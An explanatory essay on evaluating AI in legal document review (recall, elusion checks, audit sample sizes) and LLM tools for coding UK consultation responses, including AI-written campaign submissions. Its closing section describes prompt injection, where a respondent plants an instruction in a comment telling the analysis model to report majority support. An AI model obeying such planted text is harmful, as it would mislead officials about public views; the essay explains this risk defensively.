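1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / responsive documents in the sample)

or about 11 percentage points for the managed review. Cutting that to 5 points would take about 350 responsive documents, and at 7.3% richness an expert would have to read roughly 4,800 documents to come across that many. At 1% richness it would take 35,000. A sample of 1,000 from such a collection would contain only about ten responsive documents. If the review had found nine of them, the interval would run from 55% to nearly 100%, which is hardly worth reporting to a judge.

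### How the Redgrave comparison worked

The documents came from a public archive of files from the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt, and only those that bore on legal compliance counted as responsive. Keeling, the study's lead author, summarized it in *Results Are In*, on the website of Relativity, which makes both the LLM tool and the classifier. According to that summary, one lawyer spent about 18 hours on the LLM review. The managed review took 24 people a total of 1,123 hours over seven business days.

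Redgrave took some care to make the test fair. The contract reviewers did not know they were in a study, according to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). Cimplifi supplied the reviewers and hosted the data, while Redgrave supervised. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the researchers also counted close calls against the LLM tool.

The first line of Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises the study's 98% saving in working hours, but that figure holds only if nobody reads the documents the LLM tool selects. The tool selected about 22% of the sample, which would be about 10,000 documents in the whole collection. The contract reviewers read 31 to 40 documents an hour, depending on whether their hours include a batch they coded later. At that pace, checking the tool's selections would take another 250 to 330 hours, and the saving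 would be closer to 70% or 75%, which is still large. Keeling acknowledges that the tool selected more broadly and would send more documents to people for checking.

### The check that gave 100%

The managed review had a quality check of its own, of a kind that lawyers commonly use and courts have accepted. When the classifier stopped finding responsive documents, 10,595 remained that it had never put in front of a reviewer. The team sampled this pile and found nothing responsive. The calculation is

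recall = coded responsive / (coded responsive + estimated responsive among the unread)

Recall is the share of relevant documents that the review found. If the number of missed relevant documents is set to zero, calculated recall is 100%, however badly the reviewers did. The expert used a random sample to estimate recall at 64%.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* quotes the Redgrave lawyers' explanation that a review can miss a responsive document in two ways. The classifier may never show it to anyone, or a reviewer may read it and wrongly reject it. The check samples only documents that nobody has read, so it cannot detect a reviewer's mistake. The mistake may also spread, because the classifier learns from it and ranks similar documents lower.

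At least by the expert's standard, the reviewers made almost all the mistakes in this case. Cormack and Grossman calculate that the classifier had selected 97% of the responsive documents for review, or about 71 of the 73 in the sample. The reviewers accepted only 47, so they had read and rejected about 24 of the 26 missing documents. They later coded the 10,595 leftover documents as well. Reading the entire collection would not have raised recall, which Cormack and Grossman say could not exceed 64% given how much the reviewers and the expert disagreed.

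The remedy is to sample all three piles: documents that reviewers accepted, documents that they rejected, and documents that nobody read. ACEDS, in an article whose author advises plaintiffs in large lawsuits, illustrates the difference with an invented collection of five million documents:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
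| Responsive in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated responsive in the pile | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

Checking only the unread pile gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Checking all three piles gives 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. The example assumes that reviewers were wrong about 40% of the documents they rejected, which is extreme compared with about 4% in the Redgrave sample. At 4%, checking all three piles would give a recall of about 67%, so checking only the unread pile would overstate recall by 9 points instead of 39.

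But gaps of that larger size occur in practice. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe tests for a lawsuit over the collapse of an Irish insurance company, with more than 300 million documents and experienced barristers as reviewers. For six categories of document, they measured one commercial tool's recall both by checking unread documents and by fuller sampling. In one category, the check gave 94% and the fuller sampling 73%. In another, the check gave 67% when the original reviewers did it and 93% when a separate pair did, while the fuller sampling gave 43%.

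The shortcut did not always give the tool a higher score than fuller sampling. In a third category, the separate pair's check gave 40%, compared with 59% from fuller sampling. In a fourth, two pairs of barristers checked the same review and arrived at 89% and 15%. Harbison and colleagues suspect that checkers usually apply a stricter standard than in an ordinary review, because every document they call responsive lowers the score. One category was defined so vaguely that checkers could justify rejecting almost anything, and there the two checks gave 98% and 100%. Some of the researchers had developed a competing tool, but that matters less here because these figures compare two ways of checking the same tool.

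Some American judges now insist on fuller sampling. ACEDS reports that the defendants in the *Uber* litigation over sexual assaults on passengers and in *Insulin Pricing*, a 2025 ruling, proposed to check only the unread documents, but the courts required samples from all three piles. Judges have been much less willing to set a minimum recall. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, notes that the court in *Uber* ordered the company to disclose its estimated recall but declined to say what figure would be good enough.

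Lawyers also use a cruder method: they estimate the number of responsive documents from a sample at the start and stop when reviewers have marked, say, 70% as many. In the Redgrave collection, this method would have given an impossible recall of 164%, because the reviewers marked about 5,400 documents as responsive, while the expert's sample implies there were about 3,300.

### What the reanalysis changes

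Cormack and Grossman object that 88% and 64% describe different tasks, though they don't dispute Redgrave's measurements. In the managed review, a document counted as selected only if the classifier had shown it to a reviewer and the reviewer had accepted it, which they call a filtered process. The LLM tool's process was unfiltered because its selections went straight into the result. Removing the human filter can only raise recall, since no reviewer can reject a relevant document that the software selected, but it normally lowers precision.

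They therefore compared the two tools with the same person, or nobody, having the final say:

| Recall, by the expert's standard | LLM tool | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have the final say | 59.5% | 64% |
| Software has the final say | 88% | 97% |

The LLM tool is behind in both rows, but the second row is less unfavorable to it than it looks. The classifier reaches 97% only if all 34,409 documents it had shown to reviewers, or 76% of the collection, count as selected. Only about one in eleven of those would be responsive. The LLM tool reached 88% by selecting 22% of the collection. Cormack and Grossman themselves say that a court would probably consider the classifier's version disproportionate.

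A fairer opponent is S-CAL, their method that learns from a fixed sample. Trained on 2,000 of the contract reviewers' decisions, it did about as well as the LLM tool over 20 runs, within the margin of error of the expert's sample. Cormack and Grossman also report how far each process agreed with the expert, using a measure called overlap. This is the number of documents that both called responsive, divided by the number that at least one did. Overlap can be converted into an F1 score:

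F1 = 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap)

| Compared with the expert | Overlap | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM tool, strict setting | 0.421 | 0.59 |
| S-CAL | 0.361 | 0.53 |
| Contract reviewers | 0.322 | 0.49 |
| LLM tool, with marginal documents and errors | 0.275 | 0.43 |

The 88% recall is from the bottom row, which counts documents the tool labelled marginal or failed to process as selected. With the strict setting, the tool had lower recall, but its selections matched the expert's judgments more closely than anything else in the test, including S-CAL. The difference from S-CAL could be due to chance, since the sample had only 73 responsive documents. Still, the result is in slight tension with Cormack and Grossman's emphasis on their own method.

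S-CAL also agreed with the expert more than the reviewers who had trained it did, though the gap was again small. A reviewer's occasional slips don't form a pattern that a classifier can learn, so some of the errors probably cancelled out.

The two methods are closer in the human time they require than either side suggests. S-CAL needs eleven hours of coding at three documents a minute, but would need 50 to 65 at the contract reviewers' pace, compared with 18 for the LLM review. S-CAL costs almost nothing to run, while the price of running the LLM tool on this collection is unknown.

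The two sides also disagree about precision. Redgrave blames the low figures on the low richness of the collection. Cormack and Grossman reply that older methods reached precision of 67% to 88% in the 2009 TREC experiments, where richness was at most 1.5%. Those results show that high precision is possible in a sparse collection, but they don't refute Redgrave, because the same error rates give lower precision in a sparser collection. If only 1% of the remaining files in the archive of 1.4 million are responsive, the LLM tool's error rates in this test would give a precision of about 5% on those files.

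The Redgrave team doesn't appear to have published a reply. Its paper had already conceded part of the criticism by attributing the 64% to the reviewers, the quality control and the calibration together, rather than to the algorithm. The reanalysis does little to weaken the finding that a lawyer with an LLM tool and 18 hours found more of what the expert considered responsive than 24 contract reviewers did. The study isn't good evidence that LLMs beat older classifiers, because the reviewers, rather than the classifier, missed the documents. Cameron similarly concludes that the LLM tool beat one particular set-up on a yes/no task.

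Even the surviving finding comes from one case, one team and one set of prompts, which Redgrave has kept confidential. Cormack and Grossman suggest that the person who wrote the prompts may have understood the standard much as the expert did. They also worry that the results may not carry over to a dispute nobody has written about, because opioid litigation is unusually famous. A blind competition on unfamiliar cases, like the one TREC ran for earlier tools, would help settle this, but none exists yet for LLM review, according to Legal IT Insider's *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*.

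### Experts who disagree

All these figures depend on one expert's judgment being correct. In the Redgrave study, that expert changed ten of his labels after reading the LLM tool's reasons. Confidence intervals don't account for this kind of error, because they cover only the uncertainty from random sampling.

Cormack and Grossman compare the overlap of 0.322 between the expert and the contract reviewers with figures from earlier research. A group of retired intelligence analysts had overlaps of 0.295 and 0.350 with other assessors. In a review for the US Department of Justice, two new teams each had an overlap of only about 0.16 with the original reviewers. Even one person is not entirely consistent. When a state archivist judged the same documents at two different times, the overlap between his answers ranged from 0.602 to 0.806, depending on the question.

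As F1 scores, the archivist's figures are 0.75 and 0.89. So if his first reading were the answer key, his second would score like decent but imperfect software. It makes little sense to demand 95% recall from software when the person grading it might not reach 95% against his own earlier reading. Some of the contract reviewers' "errors" in the Redgrave study were presumably defensible readings of a difficult standard, so their low scores don't show that they were careless.

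People disagree about more than borderline documents. Harbison and colleagues tested this by asking pairs of barristers to grade documents on a four-point scale. In one category, the two barristers were at least two points apart on 20% of the documents. On yes/no decisions, pairs agreed on 56% to 97% of the documents they shared. The 56% came from a category in which another pair agreed on 89%. The solicitors who checked their work knew the case very well, but disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

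Some reviewers also drifted over time. At one stage of a CAL review, when the remaining documents should have been getting less relevant for everyone, one barrister marked 97% of his batch relevant while two colleagues marked 15% and 3% of theirs. Having pairs review some of the same documents let the supervisors spot the drift quickly but didn't stop it.

A lawyer can't eliminate this disagreement, but can measure it by having a second expert code part of the validation sample. If the two experts' coding overlaps by only a third, the choice of expert may matter more than the choice of software. This supports the search specialist Jeremy Pickens's view that whether a result is defensible depends more on the method of sampling and validation than on the technology. He made the point in a 2026 panel discussion summarised by his employer, Elevate (2026).

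### The documents that decide a case

Recall also counts every responsive document equally, although a lawsuit may depend on a handful. Suppose that five documents decide a case, that a review has 90% recall, and that each document's chance of being found is independent of the others. The chance of finding all five is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

or 59%. With the LLM tool's 87.7% it is 52%, and with the managed review's 64.4% it is 11%. To have a 90% chance of finding all five, a review would need a recall of about 98%.

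Real misses tend to cluster rather than occur independently. If the five documents are replies in one email thread, a reviewer or tool that finds one will probably find the rest. In the extreme case, the review finds either all of them or none, and the chance of finding all five is 90%. The true figure would then lie between 59%, which assumes independent misses, and 90%. If any one of the five would prove the lawyer's point, independent misses help, because they raise the chance of finding at least one to 99.999%.

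A bigger problem is that important documents may not be typical. An email that openly admits wrongdoing is easier to recognise than most documents, but people with something to hide often write vaguely, as when Blair and Maron found an accident described as an "unfortunate situation". Recall for these vaguer documents could be well below the average, and a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them.

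Courts have sometimes asked how important the missed documents were, as well as how many there were. In *BCBSM v. Walgreen* (2023), according to Ahmadia and colleagues, the validation worksheet was meant to estimate both the number of responsive documents the review had missed and how material they were. Importance matters because a thousand missed copies of a newsletter matter less than one missed memo. In the Redgrave study, the managed review missed roughly 1,170 documents and the LLM tool missed roughly 400, but we can't tell from these totals whether any of the missed documents would have changed the case.

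The side that receives the documents can look for omissions without sampling. ACEDS suggests using AI to find emails that mention an absent attachment or report, months in which an executive seems to have written nothing, and files that appear in public records but not in the production. Such a search can't estimate recall, but it is more likely than a small random sample to lead someone to a particular missing memo.

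### What an audit can guarantee

A recall estimate gives a best guess and a range around it. Lawyers may instead want an upper limit on how many documents a review missed, for example by showing with 95% confidence that it missed fewer than 100. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) calculates how many documents a person must read to support such a statement, without relying on approximations that fail in small samples.

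Nobody can learn what a process missed by examining only what it selected. Two collections could have identical selected documents even if everything in the set-aside pile is irrelevant in one and responsive in the other. An auditor who reads only the selected documents can't tell the two collections apart, and so has to allow for the worst case. The audit must therefore draw on the set-aside pile. For a managed review, that pile has to include the documents reviewers rejected as well as those they never saw, or the audit will repeat the mistake behind the 100% figure.

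Suppose the auditor reads n documents from that pile and finds nothing responsive. If the true elusion were e, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − e)ⁿ. The auditor needs this to be 5% or less:

| To show that elusion is at most | Documents to read, if none is responsive |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

A low elusion rate can still mean many missed documents, even though these samples seem to take little work. The LLM tool in the Redgrave study set aside about 35,000 documents. A sample of 299 from that pile with no relevant documents would still be consistent with 350 missed documents.

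To rule out a specific number of missed documents, the auditor has to read far more. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the number of readings grows in proportion to the size of the pile divided by the number of misses to rule out. For a pile of 35,000, and again assuming that the sample turns up nothing responsive, a simple random audit takes about this many readings:

| To rule out | Documents to read |
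|---|---|
| 100 or more missed documents | 1,030 |
| 20 or more | 4,870 |
| 5 or more | 15,800 |
| Even one | 33,250 |

A cleverer method can't avoid this. Any audit that is wrong at most 5% of the time, and passes a pile with no misses at least 95% of the time, would require reading an average of 6,300 documents to rule out five misses, even if the auditor chose each document based on the earlier ones. So sampling can show that a review missed few documents, but proving that it didn't miss the decisive one requires reading almost every document.

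A guarantee about recall also requires a sample of the selected documents, to establish how many responsive ones the process found. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's worked example, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. The auditor reads 300 of the excluded sentences and finds none relevant, which limits the number missed to 853. The auditor also reads 500 of the selected sentences and finds 100 relevant, so the filter must have found at least 4,983. With 95% confidence, recall is at least

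4,983 / (4,983 + 853) = 0.853

If even one of the 300 excluded sentences had been relevant, the limit on misses would have risen to 1,287 and the guaranteed recall would have fallen to 79%. Two relevant sentences would have lowered it to about 75%. These are worst cases, and the actual recall would probably be higher.

The calculation assumes that the auditor never mislabels a document, which the evidence on disagreement makes doubtful. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari partly correct for this by dividing the limit on misses by the lowest share of relevant documents that the auditor can be relied on to recognise. The Redgrave contract reviewers recognised 64% of what the expert called responsive. If that were the lowest share for auditors, the limit in the example would rise from about 855 to about 1,330. Nobody knows the right percentage for a new case, and the correction doesn't extend to the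 recall guarantee without further assumptions.

The lawyers also have to settle the review process before they look at the audit results. If the audit turns up missed documents, they can use them to improve a prompt or add a search term, but they can't use the same documents to test the improved process. They need a fresh sample for that, so a team that expects to need several attempts should plan for several audits.

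## Sorting public responses to government proposals

Officials reading consultation responses have no description of what to look for, unlike lawyers, who get one in the other side's request for documents. People may be worried about cost, fairness or a drafting mistake that the ministry never noticed, and nobody can list these categories in advance. Somebody has to find them in the responses before anyone can count how many people raised each one. A response can also belong to several categories or none.

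Two British tools do this work with LLMs. The Incubator for AI built Consult, which the water commission used, for the whole of government. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) for transport. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that CAT has processed 200,000 responses and estimates that it saves 50% to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation.

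### From responses to a count

Both tools handle one question at a time and follow roughly the same steps:

1. An LLM goes through the responses in batches and lists the themes in each batch. Further prompts merge the lists.
2. Officials approve the merged list or change it, by splitting, merging, rewording, adding or deleting themes.
3. An LLM compares each response with the approved list and assigns every theme that the response mentions. This is called theme mapping.
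4. The software reports how many responses mention each theme. Officials read examples and write the report.

*Consult*, a public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the first step taken by the software of the same name. The software adds background to the question, labels each response as for or against the proposal, and uses those labels to decide which responses to batch together. It then extracts and merges the themes, and rewords them to remove any stance. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

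CAT repeats the first step several times, with the responses in a different random order each time, because an LLM can overlook things in the middle of a long input. This produces many duplicates but a wider range of themes. CAT also lists rare points that officials might want to know about, which the department calls golden insights. For theme mapping, it runs several LLM passes over each response and assigns a theme only if most passes select it.

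Earlier software looked for clusters of similar responses. DSIT tried one such program and found that officials struggled to understand the themes and that it was hard to assign a response to more than one theme. The Department for Transport also decided to use LLMs throughout, although the evidence it published for this is thin. In early tests, a method that combined LLMs with clustering had an F1 score of 0.77 for finding themes, while CAT scored 0.59 in a later test. The scores may well come from different data, so they don't show which method is better.

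### Scoring several themes at once

Suppose a reviewer finds themes A and C in a response and the software finds only A. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so the score for that response is

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

Both evaluations average these scores over all responses. This stops responses with many themes from dominating the result, but it can also hide the complete loss of a rare theme. For example, ten out of 1,000 responses might mention both A and C, while the rest don't mention C. If the software misses C all ten times and makes no other mistakes, those ten responses score 0.67 and the other 990 score 1. The average is 0.997, even though the software's recall for theme C is zero.

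### When a theme isn't on the list

Theme mapping can use only the themes on the approved list. If C never made it onto the list, the software can't assign C to anything, however clearly people wrote about it. The effect is the same as that of a bad keyword search at the start of a document review. In tests where people and CAT worked separately, CAT found 75% of the themes that people found, and its recall when mapping a list written by people was 90%. If the missing themes were as common as the others, and nobody corrected the list, overall recall would be about

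0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675

or 68%. The Department for Transport cites a 2024 experiment by Francis and colleagues in which LLMs had to generate the themes and then map them without help. The best F1 score was 0.45.

Software can miss reasons that aren't on its list, as Consult did in the Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Reviewers could label responses that gave such reasons "Other", and the Incubator for AI reports that they added this label to 14% of responses. Consult could use the label too, but did so only 47 times, compared with 793 for the reviewers. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", because the response had given a reason.

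Reviewers used "Other" for responses whose theme was missing from the list, but also for generally negative responses and sometimes by mistake. They later noticed that Consult's first, longer list had included most of the missing themes, which were lost at some point as the software merged themes and officials edited the list. The officials had found the approval stage exhausting, partly because they thought they couldn't correct the list afterwards, and later said they should have changed it less.

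A later consultation on disability benefits went better. Reviewers decided that 4.5% of responses made a point that wasn't on the list.

### What the Consult evaluations measured

That consultation, which the Department for Work and Pensions ran in 2025, was also the subject of the largest published test of Consult. The Incubator for AI had 125 people check the software's themes for 87,738 responses to 17 questions. Two people independently checked each of 17,000 responses in the first phase, and one person checked each of the other 70,738 in the second. The table compares the F1 scores with those from other exercises.

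| Responses | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers or groups |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | – |
| Water commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Disability benefits, check after closing date | 0.849 | – |
| Disability benefits campaign, first phase | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Disability benefits campaign, second phase | 0.86 | – |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's sorting of responses on disability benefits matched reviewers' sorting more closely (0.816) than reviewers matched each other (0.710). However, the score between reviewers comes from the first phase and Consult's from the second. Policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the two phases, and a clearer list of themes could have raised agreement among reviewers too.

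The design is also a problem because reviewers saw Consult's themes on the screen and changed the ones they disagreed with. Suppose two reviewers start from the same labels and each changes a random 20% of responses as a matter of taste. Each reviewer will agree with Consult on 80% of responses, but the reviewers will agree with each other on only about 64% (0.8 × 0.8), because either may have made a change. Consult would then appear to beat human agreement whether or not its labels were good.

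The real reviewers weren't changing labels at random. They left 73% of responses unchanged in the second phase, which by the same calculation would give 53% agreement between two people. In the first phase, two people agreed exactly on 65%. Either the reviewers changed less in that phase or, more likely, they were often correcting the same mistakes. They were also about three times as likely to add a theme as to remove one, so Consult probably assigns too few themes by their standard.

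The UK government's comparison for the water commission was even more generous to Consult, because Consult could match either of two expert groups, while each group could match only the other. The government announced that Consult had agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, and that the groups had agreed with each other 55% of the time.

An earlier and much smaller test seems to have avoided the problem. Two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior colleague's own labels served as the correct answers. DSIT reports that Consult matched the senior colleague's themes 62% of the time, while the advisers matched them 70% to 73% of the time. The two advisers agreed with each other 62% of the time. The test gave no credit for partial matches, and all three people may have shared an understanding of the subject that the software lacked. Consult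 took three minutes and the advisers took six hours, and the advisers also skipped or misplaced some answers. Still, this is the only test of Consult discussed here in which people clearly did better.

The campaign results are harder to explain. A third-party website had collected its own responses on disability benefits, and the Incubator for AI tested Consult on three of the questions. In the first phase, the reviewers agreed with Consult slightly less than they agreed with each other. Random changes by the reviewers would have produced the opposite, so the two must have made many of the same corrections. In the second phase, the F1 score rose to 0.86.

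The evaluation treats the second result as encouraging but doesn't explain why agreement roughly doubled. Reviewers could see Consult's answers in both phases, so that alone can't explain the increase. It might be due to a revised list of themes, different reviewers, or the same reviewers making fewer changes as they got used to the software. I wouldn't put much weight on the 0.86 until we know the cause.

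For many purposes, exact labels matter less than the order of the themes. On disability benefits, the reviewers' changes moved each theme by half a place on average, and only 4 of 140 themes moved more than two places. These figures exclude themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question. In one Scottish question, Consult counted 318 mentions of the first theme and 277 of the second, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329. This reversed the top two themes, which might matter to a minister who reads only the first line of the summary.

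Neither tool appears to be much worse at sorting responses from particular groups. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for disabled respondents and 0.815 for others. CAT did about as well on responses by people whose main language wasn't English as on others, although those people came from an online research panel and probably wrote better English than some members of the public.

### CAT's blind test

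A blind evaluation is one in which the people doing the labelling don't see the software's answers first. The Department for Transport ran one for CAT, and also measured how much officials changed CAT's work in live pilots:

| | Blind test | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Theme recall | 75% of 165 themes | 90% of 480 themes |
| Questions used to test themes | 11 | 32 |
| Mapping F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
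| Responses used to test mapping | 9,098 | 720 |

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, may not explain the whole difference, because the data also differed. The results for themes can be partly compared, since both columns include questions from the same call for ideas on transport strategy. On those questions, recall averaged 75% in the blind test (three questions) and was 84% in the live pilot (19 questions), which narrows the gap from 15 percentage points to about 9.

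Even those 9 points may not all be due to bias. Someone writing a list from scratch might have one theme for "accessible travel", while CAT has separate themes for buses and trains. An official who sees CAT's version may reasonably keep it. The scoring also differed. In the blind test, another LLM decided whether two themes matched, while in the live pilots the department counted officials' edits.

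No question appears in both mapping tests, so the comparison is rougher. In the blind test, crowd-workers labelled the responses for eight questions and the department's own researchers did so for three. CAT's F1 score averaged 0.72 against the crowd-workers and 0.82 against the researchers. Social researchers also did the checking in the live pilots. If that makes the department's researchers the fairer comparison, about 0.07 of the 0.18 gap comes from the labels or the questions. The other 0.11 would include any automation bias, but also the benefit of mapping themes that CAT had mostly worded itself, and possibly the effect of newer models. This estimate rests on three questions, one of which scored only 0.71.

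A better test would give the same responses to two equal groups of reviewers, one with CAT's labels and the other with a blank form. Neither the Incubator for AI nor the Department for Transport did this in these evaluations. Such a test would take very little work compared with having 125 people check 87,738 responses.

The department describes CAT's performance as comparable to that of human experts. It measured agreement on mapping with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. On the eight crowd-worker questions, CAT's kappa with people was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than people's kappa with each other, but crowd-workers aren't experts. On the one question that two department researchers labelled independently, their kappa was 0.77 and CAT's was 0.60, based on 50 responses. CAT did much better than people on another 50 responses,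 from a survey in Ukraine, but its score there came from a reviewer who had seen its answers.

The department found no study comparing lists of themes that separate teams of people had built from the same responses, so there is no human benchmark for theme generation. Two teams might also find only 75% of each other's themes. Half of CAT's themes in the blind test matched nothing on the human list, and the department couldn't tell how many of these were real themes that people had missed, how many were too minor to list, and how many the software had made up.

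### How many responses officials should read

The main safeguard against a missing theme is for officials to read some responses themselves. The Department for Transport built a calculator that suggests how many to read. The department simulated 200,000 consultations with different numbers of responses and themes, and recorded how often a random sample of responses contained at least 95% of the themes. A statistical model of these results estimates how large a sample officials need to be about 95% confident that it contains that share of the themes.

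The department's example has 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each appearing in at least 5% of responses. The calculator suggests reading 120. A simpler calculation shows why this is about right. The chance that a sample of 120 contains no example of a theme that appears in 5% of responses is

0.95¹²⁰ = 0.002

or 0.2%. With 15 such themes, the chance of missing at least one is about 3%. The total number of responses hardly matters, so an official could read about the same number for a consultation with 100,000.

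Reading 120 responses takes between one and six hours. The department treats the suggested number as a starting point and says officials should keep reading if they are still finding new themes when they reach it. This is sensible because the calculation assumes that officials recognise a theme the first time they see it, and someone who has just read CAT's list might not.

The result also depends heavily on the 5% figure. A theme that appears in 1% of responses has a 30% chance of being absent from the sample. If a single respondent out of 5,000, an engineer, has spotted a fatal flaw, the sample has a 2.4% chance of including her response.

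### What a count leaves out

The biggest problem with reporting a consultation as a list of common themes is that one engineer's point may be worth more than the other 4,999 responses put together, but would appear at the bottom of the list, if at all. CAT's "golden insights" are meant for cases like this. In the live pilots, the software found 90% of the 749 insights that officials approved. That figure mostly measures how many of CAT's suggestions officials kept, because they had little chance of noticing any it missed. In a consultation on booking driving tests, each question received about 25,600 responses on average, so officials who read a few hundred would almost never come across a rare point that CAT had overlooked.

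Somebody could easily run a direct test by writing a few technically important responses, hiding them among thousands of real ones in a copy of the data, and checking whether the software brings them up. Officials can also have experts read the long submissions from organisations in full, as the water commission did, though that wouldn't help an engineer who wrote as a private citizen.

Neutral themes can also hide which options people supported or opposed. Geist reports that some of the experts who advised Canada on AI thought that grants were shielding companies from the market, and that the government should buy their products instead. A list with "grants" and "procurement" as separate themes would show that people had mentioned both, but not that these experts wanted one in place of the other. Officials would need to read the responses, or at least have the software record who was for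 and against each option.

Counts can look more precise than they are. CAT gives each percentage a confidence interval, but the interval covers only the variation one would expect from a different set of similar respondents. For a theme in 10% of 25,600 responses, that is less than half a percentage point either way. Mapping errors could be far larger. In the blind test, CAT found 90% of the themes that people had assigned, but only 71% of the themes it assigned were correct. A tool with those error rates would report a 10% theme at roughly

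10% × 0.90 / 0.71 = 12.7%

which is well outside the interval. The people who respond to consultations also choose to do so, and may not resemble the wider public. For both reasons, the department's guidance prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages.

Vague wording without any numbers isn't much better. Canada's ministry wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract AI talent. BetaKit points out that the ministry didn't say who these respondents were or how many held this view. Publishing the counts with a warning about their accuracy would have let readers judge for themselves.

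### Campaigns and copies

Responses from an organised campaign can far outnumber all others. On one question about who was responding, the Independent Water Commission received 1,650 answers directly and 24,340 through a joint campaign by 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. If a question about policy had drawn the same numbers, a point that every direct respondent made but no campaign respondent did would appear in only 6% of responses.

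The commission merged campaign answers with the rest only where the campaign had asked the same question, and noted where this had greatly increased the numbers. It reported other campaign answers separately, including 970 responses from the anglers' charity WildFish that all followed one template. This seems the right approach. Readers need to know both the number of templates and the number of senders, because counting a template once would ignore that 970 people cared enough to send it, and counting it 970 times in the main results would make one argument look like 970 independent ones.

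Software can find exact copies with hashes and near-copies by comparing the text, as in a document review. Officials can then assign themes to the template once and apply them to every copy. This saves money and prevents identical letters from getting different themes, which can happen because an LLM's output varies from run to run. Near-copies need more care, because a person who adds a paragraph about her own flooded house to a standard letter has provided new evidence, which the software shouldn't discard with the duplicate text.

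In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, recommended that the government give agencies a shared tool for grouping duplicates among mass comments. It also suggested that campaigns submit one comment with many signatures. US agencies have to address the significant points in the comments however many people made them, since rulemaking isn't supposed to be a vote.

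The number of comments can still influence the outcome. In 2025 a regional air-quality regulator in Southern California considered phasing out gas water heaters and furnaces. It received more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, a campaigning platform that advertises AI-written messages, and its board rejected the plan seven to five. Wilkins, in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*, relays the Los Angeles Times's finding that at least three of the supposed senders didn't know about the comments sent in their names. Sources at the regulator told the newspaper that the volume of comments had affected the decision, and the campaign's organiser agreed. It's unclear how much of the text AI wrote. Better theme mapping would not have helped, because the board needed to know who had sent the comments.

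### Machine-written comments

Officials did check the responses to the British vaping consultation that Black described. Researchers at Edinburgh and Bath found that the health department had excluded 90,835 responses as fraudulent, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026). That left 27,921, which fits the "nearly 28,000" in the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation*.

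The fraud was fairly crude. Many responses came in quick succession from a few internet addresses and repeated much of the same wording, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid To Stop*. All but two chose the same multiple-choice answer against restrictions on disposable vapes. A simple script could have done all this in 2023 without an LLM, although press reports call the senders "AI bots". The researchers couldn't establish who was behind it.

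A campaign against stricter European tobacco rules was more sophisticated. NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company’s AI tool* (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the Dutch submissions to an EU consultation were entirely AI-written, and that journalists traced most of them to a tool linked to Philip Morris. Users picked the points they wanted to make and the tool wrote the text. *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, an article by the French anti-smoking campaign Génération Sans Tabac, reports that only one of the eleven points on offer supported stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, the tool added arguments against regulation that the user hadn't selected.

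This is harder to deal with than a bot attack. The wording can vary, so a search for duplicates may find little, and a real person may be behind each submission. Many people who struggle with writing have good reason to use AI, and deleting everything that looks machine-written would silence them too. But officials would be wrong to treat these submissions as hundreds of separately written opinions. It is probably best to report them separately, like any other campaign, though someone has to detect the campaign first.

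The Dutch advertising watchdog eventually ruled that the campaign fell under the country's ban on tobacco advertising, because Philip Morris had paid for the tool and the texts presented alternative tobacco products favourably (Tobacco Reporter, *Dutch Regulator Rules on PMI’s EU Consultation Campaign*, 2026). The company said it was contributing to the public debate. A ruling on these grounds wouldn't stop a similar campaign by a company whose products can be advertised legally.

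Chris Schmitz, a researcher whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, suggests limiting each citizen to one response. This would stop one person from submitting thousands, but officials would have to verify identities, which could put off people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A company could also still write a response for each of thousands of willing people. Local councils may find any of this difficult, since few have the health department's technical staff.

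### Text planted for the software

A respondent can also try to manipulate the LLM directly, which is known as prompt injection. The software puts its own instructions and the public's responses into the same input, and an LLM has no completely reliable way to keep them apart. Someone could end a comment with an instruction to record that most people support the scheme. A human reader would find this odd, but the model might follow it.

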